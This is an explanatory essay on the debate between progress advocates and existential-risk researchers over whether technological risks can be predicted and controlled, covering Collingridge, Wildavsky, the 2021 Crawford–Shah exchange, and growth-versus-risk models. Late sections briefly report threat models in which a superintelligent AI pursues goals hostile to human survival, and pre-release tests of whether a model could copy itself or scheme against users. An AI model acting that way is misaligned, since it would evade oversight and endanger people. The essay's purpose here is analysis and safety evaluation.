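# Can Technological Risks Be Predicted and Controlled in Advance? A Central Disagreement in Debates on Extinction Risk and Progress

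## What it means to predict and control a technological risk

Progress advocates and existential-risk researchers agree that technology has made human life better and that it could end badly, but they disagree about what to do next. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), Jason Crawford, a writer who advocates progress, compared humanity to passengers in a car on a highway. Both groups think the trip is good, and that going faster would be better as long as nobody crashes. Existential-risk researchers think the car is out of control and want a better grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates, and perhaps even want to slow down. Progress advocates think the car is already slowing down and want to speed it up again. They agree that it probably needs better steering too, but consider that less urgent.

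The crash in this picture is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes a field about two decades old that tries to identify such catastrophes and their possible causes. Many of the people who prioritize this work belong to effective altruism (the "EA" of Crawford's title), a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources. Progress advocates, many of them in the progress studies movement, prioritize sustaining or speeding up technological and economic progress. Crawford was looking for the crux (a question whose answer would change a person's position on the wider dispute). One candidate was his own view, from the same year, that people's ability to predict and control future risks is too low to justify a general fear of progress. Judging that view requires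 care, because people use both "predict" and "control" in several senses.

### Prediction and control, with the car as the example

Predicting a risk can mean identifying the hazard, estimating how likely it is, or estimating when it will occur. People can do one of these well and fail at the others.

Some risks are easier to name in advance than others. Any early motorist could see that cars would hit people, but smog was harder to foresee. Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog of Los Angeles to car exhaust only in the 1950s, as the environmental law professor Edward Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), and by then the city was full of cars.

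Probability is easier to estimate, at least for crashes. The British government report *Traffic in Towns* (1963) counted 6,709 road deaths in 1962, 761 of them children. In a population of a little over fifty million, that comes to about one chance in 8,000 for an average person that year. The report also forecast that there would be more than four times as many cars in 2010 as in 1962, with most of the increase in the years immediately ahead. Town planners needed to know the timing because traffic jams due in five years call for different decisions than those due in forty.

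Control can mean prevention, as when brakes, driving tests and speed limits stop crashes before they happen. It can also mean correction, which is detecting a harm and repairing it before it becomes irreversible. Smog was controlled this way. As Parson says, people started cleaning up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, but the controls did catch up. He adds that this works only if nature doesn't collapse in the meantime.

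Preventing harm from a technology depends on prediction much more than correcting it does. Nobody could have required an anti-smog device on a car in 1910, because nobody had identified the hazard, but people could still clean up smog once it appeared, even if they had never expected it.

### Randomness and ignorance

In 1962, estimating how many Britons would die on the roads the following year was a fairly ordinary problem, even though nobody could have said which ones. The uncertainty in such an estimate is mostly randomness, and because the same kind of event happens thousands of times under similar conditions, the individual accidents average out. If road deaths were independent of one another, chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 6,709 by about its square root, which is 82, or a little over one percent. The real scatter is larger because some crashes kill several people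 at once, but an insurer can still work with it.

Ignorance is a lack of knowledge about the process itself, and a record without catastrophes does little to reduce it. Suppose a technology has run for fifty years without a catastrophe, and the chance of one is some fixed *p* each year. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)^50, which is nearly 100 percent if *p* is one in a million and still about 8 percent if *p* is one in twenty. Fifty years without a catastrophe therefore can't confidently rule out even the higher risk, and a new technology lacks even that much evidence. For human extinction, the record is also useless because nobody would survive to observe one that included an extinction.

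Without records, people have to reason from theory. As the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky (1979) wrote in *Trial Without Error*, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." In an article for Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky give the example of a three-millionths of one percent chance of dying of cancer because a space probe loses control as it swings around the Earth, burns up and releases plutonium. Such a number has to come from a model of the probe, the atmosphere and the human body rather than from a count of deaths. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model leaves out something important, that chance can easily outweigh the calculated risk.

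Specialists disagree about how to express this sort of ignorance. Bayesians assign a probability to every uncertainty, even an unprecedented catastrophe, and revise it as evidence comes in. Others would call the same catastrophe unknowable. Parson remarks that the choice between "very improbable" and "unknowable" mostly reflects how Bayesian the speaker is. Some theorists use two numbers, called Belief and Plausibility, with a gap between them that is wider when there is less evidence.

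### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but tend not to know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

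In his account, regulators are ignorant early on because a technology's effects depend on how people build it, sell it and rearrange their habits around it, and much of that has not happened yet. He thought control becomes difficult later because of what he called entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the new one, and so do firms and customers who would lose from a change. In 1900 there were around 8,000 cars on each side of the Atlantic, according to a book review on the website Resilience, and changing course would have been easy. According to the same review, car companies then shaped regulation in their own favor, and the resulting lock-in is hard to undo.

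Collingridge gave a good deal of advice on escaping his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite the dilemma and seldom engage with the rest of his work. He wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and fix cheaply. That favors low fixed costs, many small units over a few huge ones, and keeping several options open. He also thought people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps.

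Electricity was one of Collingridge's examples. Planners who fear a shortage build large power stations. Consumers adjust to the extra supply, demand grows, and the high forecast appears to have been right. Meanwhile, a more flexible system of smaller generators, or energy saving, looks like the risky choice. Collingridge distrusted forecasts partly for this reason, and he also objected to analysts who express their ignorance as a single probability. He judged a technology by how easily people could correct it, which they can often assess without knowing what will go wrong.

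Parson objects to the early half of the dilemma because the harms of a new technology are often well understood, contrary to what Collingridge assumed. A novel engine, for example, still burns a known fuel and gives off known gases. Parson writes that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table", and most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years involved such familiar harms. The long and bitter fights came when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, as they did with smog and with the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons, gases that were already in wide commercial use. Parson therefore expects a new mechanism of harm to be a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

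This seems right, and it narrows the dilemma considerably without resolving it. Parson himself lists artificial intelligence among the weakly defined technologies whose risks depend on what people decide to do with them. For those technologies, early ignorance is as bad as Collingridge said. Writers on AI policy still use Collingridge's framework. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) combines it with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

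### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky started from much the same ignorance but drew a different conclusion. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. In anticipation, a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear and to learn from them. A passage from the book in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), a reposted *Reason* magazine article, gives an example from medicine. A ban on certain drugs is anticipation, while an innovative biomedical industry is a source of resilience.

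Wildavsky had set out the argument nine years earlier, in his letter on nuclear power. People learn by making mistakes, so a rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error also prevents learning. People can imagine far more harms than occur, and guarding against all of them is ruinously expensive. Small firms cannot bear the expense, so activity moves into a few large organizations, which respond to trouble late and all in the same way. Foreseen harms become rarer, but unforeseen ones do more damage because society has already spent the resources it would have used to respond.

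He supported some anticipation and called the choice a matter of balance. He would have anticipated the most likely or most dangerous harms and left the rest to resilience. For energy, this meant using a variety of sources. He did not advocate for nuclear power, and said he would want to limit it if it seemed likely to dominate the industry.

Wildavsky recognized an objection to learning from errors, which is that somebody has to survive them. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a world so precarious that the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, and wrote that people there would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. According to the publisher's summary of *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was "usually better".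 Anyone who accepts this exception has to predict which errors would allow no recovery.

### Four combinations of prediction and control

Parson treats knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it as separate conditions. Combining them gives four cases, each suited to a different policy. In the table, "control" means the capacity to control the harm, or the activity behind it, once it is under way.

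| Can people predict the harm? | Can they control it? | Policy | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Targeted safeguards | Limits on known exhaust gases from a new engine |
| Yes | No | Forewarning and avoidance | Misuse of cheap gene-editing kits after thousands of people own them |
| No | Yes | Trial and error | Smog, before anyone had connected it with cars |
| No | No | General caution | A physics experiment that might set off an unknown and unstoppable process |

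The gene-editing kits cost about $200 when Parson wrote. He saw only two broad options. Governments could step in earlier, while researchers were still developing the capability, or "give up, ride the wave" and assume all would be well.

Parson also uses the example of physics experiments at two large particle colliders, at Brookhaven on Long Island and at CERN near Geneva. Before the colliders opened, a few experts thought that collisions might conceivably trigger an event that destroyed the Earth, while others called this impossible. Physicists assessed the risk, became confident enough to proceed, and nothing bad happened. Parson allows two readings of this, both consistent with the good outcome. It may have been responsible risk management, or the assessment may have been closer to a ritual performed before a gamble that happened to succeed.

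The colliders also show that "predict" in a table like this covers both identifying a hazard and estimating its probability. Experts had done the first quite precisely but had no trustworthy way to do the second. Control is complicated here too, because funders could have refused to run the machines, but nobody could have reversed a disaster if one had happened.

Strong control can make up for weak prediction. Airliners are too complex for engineers to predict every way a disaster could happen, but redundant equipment, procedures and training stop most failures from spreading, and fatal accidents have declined for decades. *Knowledge : Control : Values*, a teaching table from Portland State University, recommends adaptive management for some problems with low knowledge and high control: acting, measuring the result and adjusting. Where both are low, it recommends working through scenarios,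 a milder response than general caution. The table's third variable, whether individuals and society benefit from the same things, changes the recommendation in several rows.

### Unpredictability as an argument for both sides

Some people have treated the unpredictability of technological risks as a reason to go ahead with new technology. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market think tank the Competitive Enterprise Institute, draws on Wildavsky to argue that many serious risks, perhaps most, are surprises. It concludes that the rational course is to get better at withstanding disasters, partly by becoming wealthier. The institute also complains that officials examine the risks of going too fast but largely ignore those of going too slow, and points out that a bicycle can be steadier at speed.

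Other writers have used the same premise as a reason for caution. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) considers harms that cascade through a complex system. Intervening early, on poor information, might prevent them, but intervention may no longer work by the time good information is available. The paper compares this to a pandemic, in which border closures do the most good before anyone knows how far the disease will spread. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) adds that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. Parson accepts some deliberate over-control under deep uncertainty, if regulators can loosen the rules as well as tighten them when evidence arrives. However, Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new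 technologies altogether.

Both arguments need a further premise about how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that going ahead with a technology gains *G* if no catastrophe follows and loses *H* if one does, and that the probability of catastrophe is *p*. Going ahead is better on average than standing still when *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *H*). If the loss would only equal the gain, the threshold is one half, and a vague worry is no reason to stop. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the threshold is 1 percent, and a forecaster who can say only that *p* is between 0.1 and 10 percent has not settled whether to go ahead. For an existential catastrophe, *H* is so large that the threshold is close to zero. Standing still also does harm, as Wildavsky would insist, because existing hazards go on killing people whom a new technology might have saved. Counting those people raises *G*, while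 being able to correct mistakes lowers *H*. So some people may agree that nobody knows *p* and disagree mainly about whether the damage could be repaired.

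## The 2021 exchange between progress advocates and existential-risk researchers

Crawford stated his doubt about prediction and control on 2 June 2021, in the comments under a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post, *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (Daniel, 2021), was a short comparison of the two groups by Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Daniel thought the groups mostly agree about the past. Both regard the Industrial Revolution as an enormous gain for human well-being that people tend to undervalue. Existential-risk researchers would also count the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb as turning points, because those gave humanity the means to destroy itself.

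Progress advocates and existential-risk researchers differ more in their expectations about the future. Progress advocates worry that science is slowing down, that new ideas are getting harder to find and that economic growth may soon end. Existential-risk researchers tend to expect progress to continue anyway, and perhaps to speed up because of AI, so they worry that people will mismanage it. Crawford called this a good characterization and then began to argue with Daniel about growth.

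### How long growth can last

At 3 percent a year an economy doubles about 21 times in 500 years, and at 2 percent about 14 times, so the faster economy ends up more than 100 times as large. An extra percentage point of growth is therefore very valuable if civilization has only a few centuries left. Daniel replied that growth at such rates can't continue for much longer than a few centuries. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who calculated that ten thousand years at the current rate would multiply the economy by 10^200, while the galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Faster growth today would therefore make growth level off some thousands of years sooner at most, which would make little difference to a civilization that lasted billions of years.

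Crawford liked the physics but would not rely on it, because he didn't trust himself to extrapolate over so many orders of magnitude. He suggested that even people who value future lives as much as present ones should perhaps discount the far future because they know so little about it. Daniel accepted part of this, but did not think such doubts were enough to "risk irrecoverable ruin". He concluded that the two sides' main disagreement was probably about whether enough people could do enough to reduce the risk of extinction, rather than about the limits to growth.

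Some arguments for growth also depend on a long-range forecast. Another commenter cited the economist Tyler Cowen, who had estimated that advanced civilization will probably last another 600 or 700 years. On that estimate, there are no billions of years to protect, and growth is the better investment. Crawford disagreed with Cowen and hoped for millions or billions of years. Their arguments for growth are hard to combine, because Cowen's depends on a fairly confident prediction of catastrophe and Crawford's depends on the claim that such predictions are unreliable.

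### The claim and the replies to it

Crawford had also objected to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of future people. They reminded him of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

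A commenter who writes as Applied Divinity Studies answered that the probability of extinction isn't tiny. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Crawford replied that his tiny number referred to the difference a particular choice makes to the risk, not to the risk itself. He wanted to know which choices would lower Ord's one in six, what people would have to give up for them, and how sure anyone was about the answers, or even about whether a given choice would lower the risk or raise it.

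He supported specific measures, such as better biosecurity in laboratories, and AI safety work if anyone had good ideas for it. But he thought he was hearing a generalized fear of progress, which he rejected on the grounds that progress is too obviously valuable and "our ability to actually predict and control future risks is too low".

Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that the fear was not general. He supported progress overall and opposed it only in a few areas, such as artificial general intelligence and certain kinds of biology, where people had given detailed arguments for danger. He had some sympathy for the doubt about control, but thought it applied just as well to progress studies. People may have equally little influence over the pace of progress, in which case the doubt couldn't be the crux of the disagreement.

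Crawford answered that it was much more obvious how to raise GDP growth by 1 to 2 percentage points a year than how to stop an AI catastrophe. People working on growth can draw on history, data and economic theory, and they can try a policy and revise it. An AI catastrophe lies almost entirely in the future, and people would have no chance to correct a mistake. He thought people working on AI safety were much more likely to realize too late that they had focused on entirely the wrong things.

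Shah asked the next day how much greater. He found a tenfold difference plausible, though higher than his own estimate, but a thousandfold difference indefensible. Researchers in neither field can experiment on what they care about. Nobody can build a superintelligent AI just to check whether it is aligned or, for the most part, apply a policy to the entire world to check whether world GDP rises. Both fields have to use substitutes, and AI's are better in some ways because researchers can train a system now, try a proposal on it and see the result within hours or weeks. Shah granted that growth has far more historical data, but he didn't think this could be the difference between a good chance of having an impact and basically none.

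### What a tenfold or thousandfold handicap would mean

Suppose that averting a catastrophe is worth 100 times as much as the growth that the same effort could produce, and let *s* be the chance that the growth effort succeeds. If poor control makes safety work ten times less likely to succeed than the growth effort, its expected value is 100 × *s*/10, or 10*s*, which is ten times the *s* expected from growth. If safety work is a thousand times less likely to succeed, its expected value is 0.1*s*, a tenth of that from growth. The two are equal when safety work is 100 times less likely to succeed, because averting the catastrophe is worth 100 times as much.

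People also disagree about that ratio. On the same day, Crawford posted *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, where one commenter judged an existential catastrophe to be at least 1,000 times as bad as a global catastrophe that was certain not to become existential. With a ratio of 1,000, even the handicap that Shah called indefensible would produce only a tie. Crawford's ratio is probably much lower, since he says he cares more about actual lives than potential ones.

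The example compares chances of success, but Crawford had spoken of the chance of failure. If growth advocates have a 5 percent chance of working on the wrong things, a chance ten times as high for safety researchers would be 50 percent. They would still have an even chance of working on the right things, which is little reason to give up. A chance a thousand times as high is impossible, because it would exceed 100 percent. Shah's last remark suggests that he meant success rates, and the argument makes more sense that way.

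Crawford's question about sign is more troubling for safety work than either figure. Suppose a safety program has a 5 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 4.9 percent chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened. The net benefit is a tenth of a percentage point, one fiftieth of what the program's supporters would calculate if they overlooked the chance of causing a catastrophe. People with plenty of influence can therefore still face an enormous handicap if they are unsure whether they are reducing or increasing the risk. Shah's experiments are a partial answer, since they can expose a method that backfires in small systems.

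The same problem affects the case for progress as a whole. One commenter on Crawford's post simulated a world of projects whose quality follows a bell curve, in which the worst projects do disproportionately more harm than the best ones do good. The world came out slightly negative overall when the average project was 0.6 standard deviations better than neutral, and slightly positive at 0.7. Nobody can measure the average quality of human projects that precisely, and the commenter suggested that the two sides look for particular projects they could both support.

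Crawford's confidence about growth also seems too high. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for well over a century, under very different governments and policies. Adding 1 to 2 points would mean raising the rate by half or doubling it, and no rich country has a proven method for doing that. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), a dialogue with the magazine editor Clara Collier, Crawford himself named the slowdown of the last fifty years or so as one motive for studying progress, and said that people should figure out why it happened. The dialogue thus presents the control of growth as partly a research problem. Shah's symmetry isn't perfect, because the data on growth are better, but it still mostly holds despite Crawford's answer.

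The exchange also covered how many people were already working in each field. In *AMA Jason Crawford The Roots of Progress*, an earlier question-and-answer session, Benjamin Todd of the effective altruism movement had told Crawford that he expected additional money and people to achieve far more in fields like existential risk. A commenter on the later post supported this view with figures. The world spends around 2 percent of GDP on research and development, whereas Ord's suggested target for reducing existential risk, 0.1 percent, would be about a thousand times what people were spending in 2021. An extra dollar achieves more in a field where the easiest work is still undone, which partly makes up for poor control.

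### Popper and Deutsch on future knowledge

Crawford's doubt has a philosophical background in the work of Karl Popper and of the physicist David Deutsch, who built on it. Popper set out the central argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws that would let people foretell its course. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. What happens to a society depends heavily on what its members come to know.
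2. Nobody can know now what people will discover later, because anyone who knew it would already have made the discovery.
3. Therefore nobody can foresee those parts of the future that depend on later discoveries.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation of how something works, and a prophecy if it would require knowledge nobody can have yet. An astronomer who gives the date of an eclipse in the next century is predicting. Someone in 1900 who described the energy supply of 2000 would have been prophesying, because physicists had not yet discovered the atomic nucleus, let alone nuclear fission.

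Some people take this to rule out even a probability. The physician astupple, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts predictions with the caveat "unless we figure out something else", but argues that nobody can give the caveat a meaningful probability. A forecaster might list five ways the century could go, assign them 90 percent in total and leave 10 percent for everything else. The 10 percent brings the total to 100, but it isn't based on any evidence about the unknown possibilities. A Bayesian would reply that a forecaster who has to act will give the unknown possibilities some weight, whether or not anyone writes it down. Both can be right, since a probability may be unavoidable and still carry very little information.

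The first premise is hard to dispute and the second is close to a truism. The weak point is the step to the conclusion, because someone can know something about a discovery's effects without knowing what the discovery will be. In 1975 Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. The forecast held for decades, although he could not have described the inventions that would make this possible. Followers of Deutsch can correctly object that a trend without an explanation might break at any time. That is a good reason for wide margins of error, but it doesn't make the forecast worthless. Popper didn't claim that it would, and he expressly allowed predictions of what will happen under given conditions, such as those economists make.

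The argument is strongest against predicting dates and probabilities for inventions that nobody has made. It is weaker against identifying a hazard, because people may already know enough to work out how the harm would occur. Crawford gives examples of a hazard that was foreseen and one that was not in *Draft for comment*, an essay on safety that he circulated some time after the exchange. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, foresaw early on that bacteria could become resistant to it. But no one at first guessed that X-rays, which people can neither see nor feel, might be dangerous.

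If the argument succeeds, it also counts against optimism. In the 2021 thread, Crawford had cited Deutsch's view that nearly all the civilizations destroyed by catastrophes could have saved themselves with a little more knowledge, such as better farming or better weapons. Applied Divinity Studies doubted that this carries over to global catastrophes. An ancient society that chose to stand still would have lost to a more aggressive neighbor, but if the United States and China agreed on limits to AI, no third party could suddenly become dominant. Deutsch's view also doesn't show that the next civilization will acquire the knowledge it needs in time. Future defenses depend on future knowledge just as future weapons do, so people who refuse to put a probability on a weapon nobody has invented can't count on someone inventing the defense.

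### Predicting the end without the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answer the doubt about prediction differently. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they answer the title's question with the example of the chess program Stockfish. A human playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, since that would take equal skill at chess, but can easily predict that it will win. In their view, the smarter AIs are, the harder it is to predict their individual actions and the easier it is to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

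This is a good reply to the view that an outcome can never be predicted unless the steps leading to it can. It also fits Popper's second premise, because the human player can predict the loss without knowing what moves Stockfish will find. But chess makes the prediction easy in several ways. Programmers built Stockfish to win, so its goal is known. The rules are complete and don't change during the game, and Stockfish has beaten people in a vast number of recorded games. Both sides also start with equal forces. A decent amateur can beat Stockfish if it starts without its queen, so the result depends on resources as well as skill.

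The forecast that a superintelligent AI would cause extinction assumes that the AI will steer toward something incompatible with human survival, which the chess example doesn't show. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this separately. They hold that training produces goals that the AI's designers neither chose nor understand, and that an AI pursuing almost any such goal would use up what humans need to live. People can examine these claims without waiting for a superintelligence. Critics of the forecast should probably dispute them, or how much power the AI would start with, because saying that the future is unknowable doesn't answer the forecast.

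Physics can also determine some end states. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humans understand the physics of energy production so well that a superintelligence would probably build an energy source they had at least considered, even if they had failed to make it work. Daniel's argument about growth had the same form, because it relied on roughly how many atoms there are and didn't require him to know anything about the technologies of the next ten thousand years.

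### What the doubt implies for speed

If people can't foresee or control the dangers of progress, it isn't obvious whether they should slow down. A commenter on *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* quoted *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute, considered what would be lost by delay. Bostrom wrote that, from a utilitarian point of view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

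The figure assumes that civilization could last for *T* years and that the value of the future is proportional to that time. A delay of *d* years then loses the fraction *d*/*T* of the value, and lowering the risk of losing everything by *r* gains the fraction *r*. The two balance when *d* = *r* × *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if *T* is one billion and *r* is one percentage point, *d* is 10 million years. Another commenter, using Crawford's car analogy, said that progress advocates treat the drive as a road trip with limited vacation time, while many longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) treat it as a move to a new home, where arriving matters far more than arriving early.

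Crawford pointed out that, by the same logic, a reduction of 0.001 percent would be worth 10,000 years, which looked to him like Pascal's mugging again. The commenter who had quoted Bostrom accepted the trade in the abstract, but said that in practice nobody knows what a 0.001 percent reduction looks like, and almost anyone asking for a billion dollars could make a case for having achieved one. Another commenter added that Bostrom doesn't base his own ethics entirely on total utilitarianism and has rejected such extreme trades elsewhere.

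The answer is very different if only people who already exist count, a view for which Crawford expressed some sympathy. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. On the very generous assumption that the technology would have saved all of them, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average, so removing that risk would justify a delay of about 16 months. Two people could therefore agree completely about what is predictable and still choose delays that differ by a factor of several million.

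Both versions of the calculation estimate how long a delay would be worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. Neither shows that a delay would lower the risk at all, and Crawford's doubt on this point is a serious objection. In the 2021 thread he had suggested that speeding up might be the best way to reduce existential risks, because people would then have more knowledge, technology and wealth to deal with them.

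Bostrom had also proposed a way to guide technological progress without stopping it. This approach, called differential technological development, means trying to change the order in which inventions arrive so that a defense comes before the hazard it protects against. Suppose that a method for making dangerous viruses and a vaccine that stops them will both exist by 2050. If the method arrives 20 years before the vaccine and carries a 1 percent chance of disaster each year, the chance of disaster before the vaccine arrives is about 18 percent. Developing the vaccine first would avoid that risk. A commenter on Crawford's post thought the worry about hazards arriving first applied mainly to research that makes pathogens more dangerous and to only some AI research, and welcomed progress in medicine without reservation.

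The strategy requires people to know which inventions are hazards and which are defenses, and Bostrom's early work shows how hard that is. As Collier and Crawford discuss, in the essay that introduced the idea, Bostrom suggested that people might have to build artificial general intelligence sooner so that it could protect them from self-replicating nanotechnology. By 2024, most people who worried about these risks considered artificial general intelligence the greater danger, so following his suggestion would have sped up the technology they feared more.

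*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, presents a model in which faster technological progress can reduce the total risk of catastrophe. Let *A* be the level of technology and *h*(*A*) the risk of catastrophe per year at that level. If technology advances at speed *v*, humanity spends 1/*v* years at each level, so the total hazard is the sum of *h*(*A*)/*v* over all the levels it passes through. Doubling the speed halves the total. If the total hazard is 0.2 at the slower speed, the chance of a catastrophe along the way is 1 − *e*^(−0.2), or about 18 percent. At twice the speed, the total is 0.1 and the chance is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or just under 10 percent. Stopping is dangerous in this model unless the present level of technology is perfectly safe, because even a small constant yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually.

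The result depends on the assumption that the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology, as it does for people who live year after year with nuclear arsenals. It no longer holds if the danger comes from the act of advancing. If each new invention carries a separate, one-time risk, people who reach the same level have taken the same risks, however long it took them. And if hurrying leaves less time to test each invention, faster progress raises the total risk. A superintelligence of the kind that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would pose this kind of one-time risk, since the danger lies in switching it on, and a few more years of alignment research beforehand might help a great deal.

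Aschenbrenner and Trammell give a second reason to expect growth to lower risk. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they are willing to spend more on safety. With good policy, the yearly risk rises at first and later falls, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. This assumes that people can turn money into safety, an ability Crawford had rated as too low. A thorough skeptic about control can therefore accept that richer people will be willing to spend more on safety, but not that the spending will lower the risk.

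### How Crawford's position has developed

Crawford is much more favorable to prediction in his later writing. In *Draft for comment* he observes that safety has mostly improved after accidents, and argues that this has to change because more powerful technology can do more damage. He writes that "we should try" to identify risks from theory, ahead of experience, as far as possible. Beyond a certain point, he thinks, this becomes impossible and the attempt turns into prophecy, in the sense used by Popper and Deutsch. He also accepts narrow or temporary bans on research. One narrow ban he supports is on certain experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, because the benefits are minor and the risks are large and obvious.

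One reader asked what the limits are and when they are tighter or looser. The draft does not answer this question. Crawford reported that the revised essay added a discussion of the order in which technologies arrive, including differential technological development.

By June 2024, in the dialogue with Collier, Crawford agreed that society can and should steer which technologies it creates. But he complained that he heard people advocate this in the abstract far more often than he saw them work out what to do in a particular field, and that without such detail it turns into calls to slow or halt everything. Collier replied that much of the work consists of building things, such as security checks for DNA synthesis machines, systems that look for new viruses in wastewater, and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs. Crawford supports all of these. He cited Bostrom's ranking of nanotechnology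 and AI as a great example of how hard it is to predict the future in detail.

They disagreed more sharply about whether the risk can be estimated. Crawford said that progress advocates are more likely to refuse to give a probability of existential catastrophe from AI and to invoke Knightian uncertainty, economists' term for uncertainty that can't be expressed as odds. Collier also has doubts about such estimates, which she thinks can give a false sense of rigor, but she didn't accept that the question is unknowable. Most arguments about the dangers of AI start from technologies that exist today and concern the next few years or decades. She said that calling the question unknowable means claiming that nobody can tell whether the world is headed for explosive change or for another few centuries of business as usual.

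Crawford nevertheless wanted companies to test AI models thoroughly before release, monitor them afterwards and plan ahead for more dangerous ones. He opposed any new agency that would have to approve AI systems, and any licensing of chips or training runs. These positions are largely compatible, because testing is a small burden compared with the harm, so naming a hazard is enough to justify it. Stopping a whole field requires showing that the hazard is likely enough to outweigh everything the field would have produced, which takes an estimate Crawford thinks nobody can make. Existential-risk researchers can answer that the probability could still be high even if he declines to estimate it.

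The dispute about whether anyone really has a general fear of progress also resurfaced when Birnbaum (2024) shared the dialogue on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Progress Studies Vs EA*. A commenter called JWS complained that Crawford was "kind-of attacking an enemy of his own making". Shah had said much the same, more politely, in 2021.

Crawford's fullest statement is *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book he published online in installments. In December 2025, he announced that MIT Press will publish a revised version. In the fifth chapter, *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he calls his attitude "solutionism". It means accepting that progress causes problems, investigating them at the first hint and solving them. He borrows from Deutsch the idea that every solution creates new problems, and asks of each new problem whether it is a better one to have and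 whether people can solve it. On this view, safety is part of progress, so delaying a drug's release to test it isn't a loss to progress.

Most of the chapter's evidence is about problems that were corrected after they had caused harm. When buildings with electric wiring began to burn in the late nineteenth century, insurers didn't know why, and some suspected arson. By the early 1890s they had traced the fires to faulty products and wiring. They then funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance by 1923. American law did not require drug companies to test for safety until 1938, a year after a toxic medicine killed over 100 people. Catalytic converters and other controls cut emissions of nitrogen oxides from cars by 76 percent, and of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 96 percent, but decades after smog appeared in Los Angeles.

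Crawford admits that the solutions often came late, but argues that people now try harder to predict problems before they observe them. His main examples are genetic engineering, self-driving cars and AI. The cars don't test Popper's argument much. Crawford cites a study in which Waymo vehicles had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers, but engineers had a century of crashes to learn from when they designed those vehicles. AI is a harder case. Before releasing its o1 model, OpenAI had it tested to see whether it could help people make biological weapons, copy itself to another computer or scheme against its users. Such tests cover hazards that somebody has already thought of, although OpenAI also asked outside experts to search for new ones.

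His ambitions for control have grown too. According to Foresight Institute's *Jason Crawford on How Technology Expands Human Choice and Control*, a summary of a podcast interview about the book, he wants people to stop thinking of climate change as something to halt and to work toward a "thermostat for the Earth". It would be odd to hope for that while believing people can do little to control large risks. His considered view seems to be that people can build control if they have enough knowledge and wealth, and that a general slowdown would leave them with less of both. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, begins from a similar hope but stresses that deeper understanding also increases the power to do damage, and asks how civilization can supply enough safety to keep up.

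In the manifesto, Crawford leaves much of that job to the scientists and engineers who develop a technology. He writes that they see its dangers first, understand them best, and are responsible for judging when it is ready. This approach depends on their motives as well as their foresight. Underwriters' Laboratories was backed by insurance companies, which lost money whenever a building burned down. No insurer would survive to pay for an existential catastrophe, so the developers of a technology that might cause one need another reason to wait.

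## Nuclear risk estimates, from the first bomb tests to reactor accidents

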